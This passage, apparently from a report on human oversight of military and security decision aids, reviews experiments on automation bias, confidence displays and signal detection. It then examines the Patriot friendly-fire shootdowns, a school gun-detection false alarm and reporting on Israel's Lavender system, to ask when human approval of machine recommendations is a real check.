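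At the checkpoint, the software could turn a second camera on any truck. It could perhaps lower the barrier by itself in clear daylight, once the commander had seen how often it stopped farmers. Firing requires far more certainty, and nobody can take back a wrong shot. A ship's defence against incoming missiles is a more plausible case for letting a machine fire, since a missile has no crew to misidentify. Even there, the designers would need good evidence that the system can tell a missile from an airliner.

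## Experiments on how people use labels, confidence displays and advice

If the checkpoint software refers its doubtful cases to the duty officer, the outcome depends on what the officer does with the label and the score. Experimenters have studied this for more than twenty years, mostly by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong and counting their mistakes.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

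In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, from disuse, which is relying on it too little. An officer misuses software by stopping every truck it flags even though most of its alerts are false. Turning off the alerts after a week of false alarms, and so missing a true one, is disuse. At least one pilot also switched off his AI assistant in tests of such assistants for fighter jets by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, because he was convinced that it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

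Automation bias, or following the machine instead of weighing the evidence, is a common cause of misuse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer stops a farmer because the screen shows "stop by force". In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, as when an officer waves through a truck with a gun on its roof.

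Experimenters look at many decisions to judge whether people misuse an aid, because one wrong decision doesn't prove misuse. If an aid is right 99% of the time and its user 80%, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

In Dzindolet and colleagues' *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), 91 college students viewed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. They worked alone or with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse overall (27% versus 13%) and at all three levels of reliability.

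That result is easy to misread, because people can misuse an aid only when it is wrong and disuse it only when it is right. If the two rates are shares of those cases, and the averages hold for each aid, 100 slides would produce these mistakes:

| Aid is right | Mistakes from misuse | Mistakes from disuse | Mistakes if students always obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 2.7 | 11.7 | 10 |
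| 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 | 25 |
| 60% | 10.8 | 7.8 | 40 |

With the best aid, disuse would cause about four times as many mistakes as misuse. Students would have made fewer mistakes by always following that aid, but far more by always following the worst one. The figures also include some mistakes that students would have made without an aid, since well-hidden soldiers are hard to see.

The same crew can trust a machine too little and too much in a single incident. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a case of wrongly distrusting a machine, because the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation suggests that this account is too simple, because the crew also trusted an IFF reply that had probably come from another aircraft.

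### Sensitivity and response bias

When soldiers with a new aid shoot more friends, they may have become worse at telling friends from enemies, or they may simply have become readier to shoot. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two numbers. Let H be the share of real targets that a person reports (hits) and F the share of harmless objects that the person wrongly reports (false alarms). Then

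sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling targets from other objects. A positive c means the person is reluctant to report a target, and a negative c means the person reports one readily.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, built an aid with two settings. It drew a rectangle on sonar images of the seabed wherever it classified something as a mine. Half the images contained a mine.

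| Setting | Mines found | False alarms | d′ | c | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms | 39 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 1.95 | 0.20 | 83% |
| More alarms | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 1.99 | −0.29 | 83% |

Both settings have nearly the same sensitivity and exactly the same accuracy. The setting with more alarms finds six more mines and raises six more false alarms. That is worthwhile for a navy that could lose a ship to a missed mine, but it would not be if each alarm led to a shot at a truck.

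People shift their bias in the same way. In Bryant and Smith (2009), *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, volunteers played an infantry soldier who had to shoot only enemies, while the experimenters varied how reliably uniforms, equipment and behaviour marked each side. Players' sensitivity, their ability to tell the sides apart, stayed about the same. They became much more reluctant to shoot when friends began to appear with unreliable markings, and slightly less reluctant when enemies did. The fall in hits, viewed alone, might have been mistaken for a loss of sensitivity.

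In the mine experiment, volunteers improved with practice, and the aid gave no further benefit. The 70 volunteers, recruited at a Canadian university, were right 70% of the time in their first block without the aid, 84% in a later block without it, and 81% or 82% with it. With the aid at the setting that gave more alarms, their sensitivity was significantly worse than in the later unaided block.

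This was a large missed opportunity. If a person and an aid are each right about 84% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, someone who combined their judgements ideally could be right about 90% of the time. To do that, the person has to overrule the rectangle when the image strongly suggests otherwise and accept it when the image is ambiguous.

### What "unknown" should mean

Two earlier combat-identification experiments tested whether people can judge how much weight to give an aid more easily if they know how reliable it is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave players a simulated rifle with an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which could confirm a friend but otherwise answered "unknown". Some players were told how often an "unknown" target was really an enemy, and others had to work it out. The informed players relied on the "unknown" answer more appropriately.

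Suppose a player meets 100 enemies and 100 friends, and the device recognises 75 of the friends. It answers "unknown" for the 100 enemies and the other 25 friends, so 80% of the unknowns are enemies. If the device recognises only 50 friends, that share drops to 67%. A player who thinks both kinds of mistake equally bad should shoot at the first device's unknowns unless the target looks more than four times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. With the second device, the player should hold fire if the target looks more than twice as likely to be a friend. A player who doesn't know which device is on the rifle can't know how cautious to be, even with perfect judgement of uniforms.

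The experiment measured reliance through response bias, since a player who relies more on the "unknown" label becomes more willing to shoot. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then added the reliability to the display and compared ways of drawing it. Players adjusted their shooting to the displayed reliability. Much of the later military work on confidence displays built on these experiments.

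Disclosure had a more limited effect in the mine task, on which Neyedli also worked. Volunteers who were told the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more, and their response bias hardly differed between its two settings (1.12 and 1.09). Uninformed volunteers became more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more alarms (1.12 and 1.01). Disclosure did not change sensitivity, so informed volunteers were no better at finding mines. Knocton and colleagues treat steadier bias and greater trust as benefits. Steadier bias is a doubtful benefit, because the ideal user would respond differently to an alarm from each setting. Greater trust is even less clearly a benefit when the aid doesn't improve performance.

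People who have no reliability figure may rely on an assumption instead. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024) reports experiments in which people judged whether a military pilot should bomb a dangerous target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. About one in four Americans approved when the bystander was a civilian, and 53% approved when the bystander was "unidentified". The researchers think approval was higher in the second case because people assumed the unidentified bystander was an enemy. Support was lower in Britain.

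The participants were members of the public answering a questionnaire, and the scenario placed the bystander beside an enemy target, which is some evidence about who the bystander was. Still, the jump is large for a word that means only that information is missing, and it conflicts with the legal presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. A display that shows "unknown" in the same red as "hostile" could make the mistake worse.

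### Soldiers with a live threat estimate

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested a changing estimate on 36 active-duty US soldiers. They analysed data from 29, after excluding the others for reasons such as discomfort, very poor performance and drowsiness.

In virtual reality, a figure in uniform walked briskly towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to judge from its camouflage whether it was friendly or enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. The camouflage pattern was friendly, enemy or a blend of the two. In one block of trials, the simulated aid drew only a box around the figure. In the other blocks, it added a threat estimate from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", shown as either a bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a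 second and grew more accurate as the figure came closer.

The researchers expected the estimates to reduce errors and the dots to work best. Neither format made much difference to the overall error rate, but distance and camouflage did. Soldiers were wrong about 40% of the time for figures that started far away and 30% for those that started near. The estimates did change which mistakes soldiers made about unblended uniforms.

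| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friendly" calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m, box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m, bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 m, dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m, box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m, bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 m, dots | 33% | 37% |

When the aid showed only a box, soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, so their "enemy" calls were wrong much less often than their "friendly" ones. Gardony and colleagues think military training had taught them this caution, to avoid shooting their own side. When soldiers could see an estimate, they remained cautious about near figures but not distant ones, for which the share of wrong "enemy" calls roughly doubled. The researchers conclude that soldiers trust an aid more when they can't see well themselves.

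The aid was least reliable at long range, where soldiers' own view was also poor and relying more on the aid would otherwise have been reasonable. Soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to answer, in which time a brisk walker covers about five metres, so many presumably based their decisions on an early, inaccurate estimate. They would have needed to know that the bar was less reliable at 75 metres than at 50.

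The estimates in the table are rough. For distant figures, the plausible ranges for wrong "enemy" calls overlap, at 6% to 34% with the box and 20% to 47% with the dots. The published range for the bar, 1% to 22%, doesn't include the bar's estimate of 39%. The range is probably a misprint, since the comparison between "enemy" and "friendly" calls is consistent with 39%. A programming error delayed the distant figures by about a second, and a points system encouraged fast answers. The study is good evidence that a confidence display can remove a useful habit, but weak evidence of how often this would happen.

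### Pilots and icing

Confidence displays had a clearer benefit in a flight simulator. Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft stall, and the correct response depends on where the ice is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that detected icing and helped them handle it. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the rest saw its confidence change during the flight. Each pilot flew 28 approaches.

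Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. These reversals may explain why the display helped so much more here than in the soldiers' task. A soldier can't undo a shot, but an aircraft responds to the controls within seconds, so a pilot who sees low confidence can try one response, watch the result and change to the other.

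*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports another icing experiment, which compared labels with recommendations. Nine pilots flew 20 simulated approaches each with a status display, which showed the icing condition, nine with a command display, which showed how to respond, and nine with no aid. Accurate information from either display improved performance. Inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display.

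The likely reason is that a pilot who reads "tail icing" still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the symptoms don't fit, whereas a command removes that step. Similarly, an officer at the checkpoint who reads "military truck" still has to ask whose truck it is, but might not ask if the display said "stop by force". With nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result gives designers a reason to prefer labels when an aid is often wrong and an immediate response isn't essential.

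Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, studied 28 volunteers, half of them experienced military pilots and half novices. In an F-16 simulator, the volunteers directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet showed a confidence score for each track, based on the four aircraft's combined sensors. Under the experiment's rules of engagement, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack.

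Each volunteer flew four missions with five tracks each. The scores were accurate for all five tracks in one mission and for only the first three in another. In the other two missions, they were misleading for all five tracks or for only the first three. Volunteers could check the combined score against each aircraft's own sensor data, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right. When the scores were mostly misleading, volunteers followed them less often, so they noticed something was wrong, but they still identified significantly fewer tracks correctly despite having access to the sensor data.

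Volunteers seemed to form an opinion of the aid from its early results and keep it for the rest of a mission. When scores were good for three tracks and then bad for two, average trust didn't differ significantly from a mission in which they were good throughout. This is worrying for any aid that works well until the weather changes, although two tracks gave volunteers little time to revise their opinion. Their trust ratings during the missions also weren't significantly related to their performance, so a commander can't assume that operators who say they trust an aid the right amount are using it well.

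### Learning to correct a score

People can learn to discount a badly calibrated confidence score if they see enough results. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 online volunteers a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. Volunteers judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out if it was. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only clue. The AI was right half the time in every condition.

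| AI's confidence | Volunteers correct, first 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Volunteers with the overconfident AI ended up doing as well as those with the standard one. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people never managed to get more than 60% of later trials right, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

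Li and Steyvers describe the process with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v the chance of its being right that the person perceives, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)),

where b is baseline trust and w is how strongly the person responds to changes in the score. A person who takes scores at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. The average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. For a stated confidence of 90% these give a perceived chance of 89%, which is nearly face value, but 50% becomes 65% and 10% becomes 29%. New users therefore tended to give too much credit to *low* scores.

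After each trial, the model changes b and w in proportion to the surprise, which is the difference between the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and v. A confident answer that turns out wrong produces a large correction. If nobody discovers the outcome, the model makes no correction.

The main obstacle to using this result at the checkpoint is that officers would see few outcomes, and only for vehicles that were stopped. An officer who stops four vehicles a day would need nearly two weeks to see 50 outcomes. If the software's errors are mainly trucks it wrongly passes as harmless, the officer could become more confident in it every day. Learning also works only if the pattern stays the same, so an officer who has learned to discount the scores in summer may have to start again when it snows.

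Designers could adjust the confidence score to allow for how users misinterpret probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) first calibrates a model and then adjusts its figures using prospect theory, an account of how people distort probabilities when they make choices. The adjusted figures improved people's decisions. But displaying an adjusted figure could cause trouble when the same number also triggers a rule. A commander who permits the barrier to fall at 95% needs to know whether that is the calibrated probability or the adjusted figure.

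### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

The experiments' results differ partly because the score's role differed. In the icing study, the score varied with the aid's actual performance, and pilots could see the consequences. In the dot study, the score was the only evidence, so people had to attend to it. In the other experiments, people also had their own opinion of the case to weigh against the score.

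In those settings, the AI's confidence often has a small effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched their answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence in the question raised appropriate switching by 12%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

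Earlier research reviewed in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* helps reconcile these results. It found that showing a model's confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's real reliability but wasn't enough on its own to improve their decisions. Someone can know that a label with 87% confidence is less reliable than one with 99% without being any better at telling which 87% labels are wrong. They need other evidence to do that, such as an image from a second camera or a view of the driver.

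The remaining error is sometimes disuse, meaning that people rely on the aid too little. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found heavy disuse. People answered 37% of difficult questions correctly alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer, although they had been told that the AI was right 76% of the time. They would probably have done much better if they had copied its answer every time. With explanations, accuracy was 49% and participants were more confident than before. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports another form of disuse, which could affect aids that label people as threats.

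Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some background in AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 and wrong about six. The researchers chose the alerts so that the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot about the same evidence.

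| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but mostly by making people agree with an AI that was usually right. The chatbot group scored barely above the 70% they would have got by agreeing every time. When people in this group had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they nearly always abandoned their own. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent answers made the evidence seem already checked. If the AI had been right about only half the alerts, agreeing with it this often would have led to many more errors.

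Nearly all these studies measure individual users on cases the experimenters chose. They support showing a score when it reflects how well the aid is working at that moment and the user can act on it, such as by looking again. They give much less support to the idea that a percentage beside a label will by itself improve the user's decision.

### When a person and a machine do better together

An organisation can also combine a person's judgement with a machine's without asking the person to weigh the machine's advice. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tried this with face recognition, using existing data from a test in which 73 people judged 84 pairs of photographs. Half the pairs showed the same person. The participants included 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, and each rated every pair from "sure they are the same person" to "sure they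 are different people". The researchers converted a face-recognition network's similarity scores to the same scale and averaged them with each person's ratings.

Averaging a person's judgments with a machine's was more accurate than using either alone when the two had similar accuracy. Accuracy here means the AUROC for telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs. A person could score up to about 0.092 below the machine and still improve the result, which for a machine at 0.947 means anyone above 0.855. For most people below that level, the average was less accurate than the machine alone.

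A simple calculation shows why a weaker partner can help. If two judges have unrelated errors of the same typical size, averaging their ratings gives a sensitivity of

(d′₁ + d′₂) / √2.

Averaging the judgments of a machine with a d′ of 3 and a person with a d′ of 2 gives a combined d′ of 3.54, which is better than either alone. If the person's d′ is only 1, the combined d′ drops to 2.83 and the machine does better alone. On these assumptions, the person needs about 41% of the machine's sensitivity for averaging to help. The benefit shrinks if the two make the same mistakes, for example because a pair of brothers looks alike to both.

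Combining only the people within the limit, and using the machine's answer in place of the others, raised the average AUROC to 0.969. Phillips and colleagues chose the limit that worked best on this same data, so a new group would probably benefit a little less. More importantly, nobody in the test saw the machine's answer, so their judgements were independent of it. A detective who receives a match and then decides whether the faces look alike loses that independence. Police could preserve the benefit by recording the examiner's rating before revealing the machine's score, as long as they had tested how accurate both were.

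### Machine-proposed plans

The US Air Force has tested advice at the next stage, where the target is already identified and staff must choose a weapon and an aircraft to attack it. In its DASH-2 trial near Las Vegas in summer 2025, software teams watched battle managers work and built tools for them. Crews using the tools then competed against human-only crews. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that the algorithm produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the human operators took 16 minutes to produce three.

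Some of the ten plans were not viable. Claude gave the example of assigning an infrared-guided weapon to a target when cloud would have blocked the weapon's sensor. He blamed the preparation time of only two weeks and expected later versions to allow for weather. But he said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

The time saved therefore depends on how long checking takes. If an operator spends two minutes on each of ten plans, the process takes 20 minutes, four more than people needed alone. If the operator stops at the first workable plan, it may take two or three minutes. Claude didn't say how many plans failed or whether the crews caught them all, so his figures measure how fast the software proposes plans but give little evidence of how good the final decisions were. An earlier press release said the trial "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

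### Students, cadets and invented aids

Most of the people in these experiments would never use such an aid at work. Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers behave differently from the public. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

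The cadets were less prone to automation bias, which the researchers think may be due to military education and training with AI. That is plausible, but the public sample came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, and AI became much more familiar between the two surveys. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey, which earned them a small amount of course credit. The comparison shows that results from the public may not apply to soldiers, but it doesn't establish that training made the difference or show how cadets would behave with a real truck approaching.

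In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), from Virginia Tech, 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification aid while wearing goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees. The aid was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Its reliability and the goggles both affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither had a detectable effect on how many enemy targets they missed. A faulty aid mainly endangered friends, as it did in the simulator experiments, including the one in which Bryant and Smith delayed a map of friendly positions by ten seconds.

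Aids invented for experiments make errors in a different pattern from real aids, even when the experimental setting is realistic. Experimenters usually decide in advance how often an aid will be wrong and spread its errors across the trials. Real errors cluster in fog or around vehicles missing from the software's list, and fog also makes it harder for the user to see. The user and the aid are therefore likely to make mistakes at the same time in fog, when a user who has learned the aid's average error rate will trust it too much.

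Targets are also far more common in the laboratory than in real use. Half the images in the mine experiment contained a mine, so 79% of the alarms at the more sensitive setting were correct. If one image in 100 contained a mine, less than 4% of the same aid's alarms would be correct. A user who got 26 false alarms for every true one might stop looking at them. Misuse found in an experiment with common targets may therefore involve an aid that people would ignore at sea.

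## When human approval is only a formality

Suppose the duty officer at the checkpoint has approved every "stop by force" recommendation the software made this month. The officer may have checked each one and found it sound, or may have stopped checking in the first week. The log would look the same either way, because it records only the recommendation, the approval and the time.

The difference between genuine approval and a formality would show only when the software was wrong. A recommendation has in effect become the decision if the person approving it would have approved it despite available evidence that it was mistaken.

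Approval rates are a poor way to find out whether human approval is only a formality. If 98 of 100 recommendations are right, an officer who catches both mistakes approves only two fewer than an officer who never looks. A commander would learn far more by switching off the barrier's motor, warning the guards, planting 20 false recommendations, and counting how many the officer refused. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice.

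### Five conditions for real approval

Approval can work as a check only if the person has independent evidence, enough time, the competence to judge and the freedom to refuse, and if a refusal takes effect. Each row below describes a checkpoint that lacks one of these five conditions but meets the other four.

| Condition | What it requires | The checkpoint without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Information that could contradict the software | The officer sees only a box, a label and a score, which look the same for a farmer's lorry and an enemy truck |
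| Time | Long enough to examine that evidence | The barrier needs an answer in three seconds, and the second camera takes ten to turn |
| Competence | Knowledge of what the evidence means and where the software fails | A clerk covering the shift sees a harvester but doesn't know that the software has no label for one |
| Freedom to refuse | No penalty for a reasonable refusal | The last officer who let a flagged truck through lost the post |
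| A refusal that takes effect | Everyone who might act learns of the refusal and stops | The officer cancels the alert, but a guard who heard it by radio opens fire |

In every row the officer keeps full formal authority.

The other conditions help little without independent evidence. An officer who has an hour to review "military truck, 87%" learns nothing more by rereading it, but might by asking a guard who can see the driver. Evidence from outside the software is not always independent. If Maven recommended the school in Minab because a database listed it as military, checking the recommendation against that database would have repeated the error.

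An officer can lose the freedom to refuse a recommendation even if no rule forbids refusing. Suppose wrongly letting a truck through would hurt the officer's career 19 times as much as wrongly stopping one, because a superior would blame the second mistake on the software. By the cost rule for choosing a threshold, an officer who thought only of their career would approve any recommendation with more than a 5% chance of being right. The commander may have intended a much stricter standard, and the officer may not notice that they have abandoned it.

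Approving a strike competently takes more than reading images. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might still turn a community against the troops who depend on it for information. Someone trained only on the software's labels can't make that judgement, however much time they have.

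Summers thinks Western forces cannot keep their current model of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay human. That seems sensible, though each of those judgements would still need all five conditions.

### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to put a number on a person's contribution. If X is the person's action and Y is the machine's classification, human responsibility is

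Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X).

H is Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain something is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has none. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the machine's output is known. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the machine's output does not account for.

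Suppose the software recommends stopping 500 of 1,000 vehicles. The officer stops 450 of those and 50 of the others. Half of all vehicles have to stop, so H(X) is one bit. An observer who knows the recommendation can predict the officer's action 90% of the time, which leaves

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The officer's share is 47%, even though the officer departed from the software's advice in only 10% of cases. Other rates of agreement give these results, if the departures fall equally on both kinds of recommendation:

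| Vehicles for which the officer follows the software | Uncertainty left, in bits | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 990 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 950 | 0.29 | 29% |
| 900 | 0.47 | 47% |
| 500 | 1 | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last two rows show that the measure has little to do with how careful an officer is. An officer who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would get 100%. An officer who always did the opposite of what the software proposed would get 0%, because the proposal would still predict every action. A conscientious officer who investigated every vehicle and happened to agree with the software each time would also get 0%.

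The figure is also an average over many cases, so it can't be used to divide responsibility for a single shot. Douer and Meyer use it to measure causal responsibility, which they distinguish from the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. An officer with an 8% share isn't 8% guilty of a wrongful shooting. Failing to check may even lower the officer's share while increasing the blame, since the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

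Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student judged from a rectangle's length whether it stood for a defective item, while a red or green square showed an aid's verdict. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped, and the overlap was larger for half the students. Every student worked with both a weaker aid (sensitivity d′ = 1.0) and a stronger one (d′ = 2.3).

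| Student's own sensitivity | Aid's sensitivity | Human share under ideal use | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted most of the results fairly well but was far off in the second row. Students who were poor at the task kept far too large a share for themselves when they had a good aid. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, so they would have done better by always copying the aid. Increasing the human share can therefore make decisions worse, and an armed force that set a minimum share for its officers would be rewarding them for disagreeing with the aid.

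### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects in the sky by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three airmen. They also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

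The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, states that a Patriot battery wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no answer and had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

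Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules and that the incident had no single cause. One cause was that the Tornado did not respond to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected its IFF equipment had lost power while appearing to work normally. The rules therefore permitted the crew to fire at what they believed was a missile, and a person approved the shot.

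That approval was weak on three of the five conditions. The crew's main independent evidence was the missing IFF reply, which fits a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder as well as it fits a missile. They had little time. Their training had focused on generic threats, with much less on false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. They were free to hold fire, and the aircraft would probably have lost its missile classification as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

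British investigators also noted that the battery was operating in "autonomous" mode. Here the term refers to the battery's missing communications equipment, not to automatic launch. The equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.

The American inquiry, by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to SpaceNews, the board thought that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets.

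Trusting the software would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. It would still give about four false warnings, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be about friendly aircraft.

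Giving operators a greater role wouldn't have been enough to save the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down and killed its crew already had the final decision. They needed better information, for example from a data link showing that a British aircraft was on its way home. The Defense Science Board listed poor combat identification and the failure to combine data from different sensors among the causes. It called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found enough support to fix it, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

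### A snack bag in Baltimore County

In the Patriot case, people approved a mistake. In Baltimore County, Maryland, staff caught the mistake and armed police came anyway.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old pupil was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice with an empty bag of Doritos. The school's cameras fed images to gun-detection software from the company Omnilert, which flagged the bag as a possible gun. The alert then passed through several hands:

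| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewers | Looked at the image and forwarded the alert to the school district |
| The district's safety staff | Reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it |
| The principal | Missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer |
| The school's police officer | Asked the local precinct for help |
| Local police | Arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the pupil, searched him and found no weapon |

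The safety staff apparently had the image, the time, the competence and the freedom to refuse, and they used them well. But their refusal did not take effect, because the principal had received the alert and had not registered the cancellation. She passed on the warning after her district had withdrawn it.

Each report also made the warning seem more credible. The principal told police there might be a weapon at a school, although the only basis for the call was the software's alert. An officer on the way there had much more reason to believe a principal than a software alert, and no obvious reason to ask whether the principal was relying on that same alert.

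The company and the district both said that the process had worked as they intended, since the software raised an alert and people reviewed it. The review did take place, but its purpose is to affect what happens next. The district could require the principal to confirm that an alert is still active before calling the police. It could also send every cancellation to everyone who received the alert and require them to acknowledge it.

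### Lavender

The most disputed case is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and had at one point marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants.

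By these accounts, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the reasons for each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Responsible Statecraft, citing +972, reports approvals that took only a few seconds.

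If the figures are right, the check could have caught very few mistakes. With 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 wrong names. Confirming that each target is male would remove any women wrongly listed but leave every civilian man. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take about 206 hours, so the army could have spent much longer on each name. The 3,700 is an estimate of names wrongly listed, not of people killed, and the error rate in a sample might not hold for the whole list.

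The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

Part of the dispute is about words, because a database that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants could fit either description. The disagreement over checks is more serious, but both accounts could be true, since a directive may require an independent examination that officers under pressure do not perform. Just Security cites the reporting as an example of operators treating a machine's recommendations as if they were decisions a person had already made.

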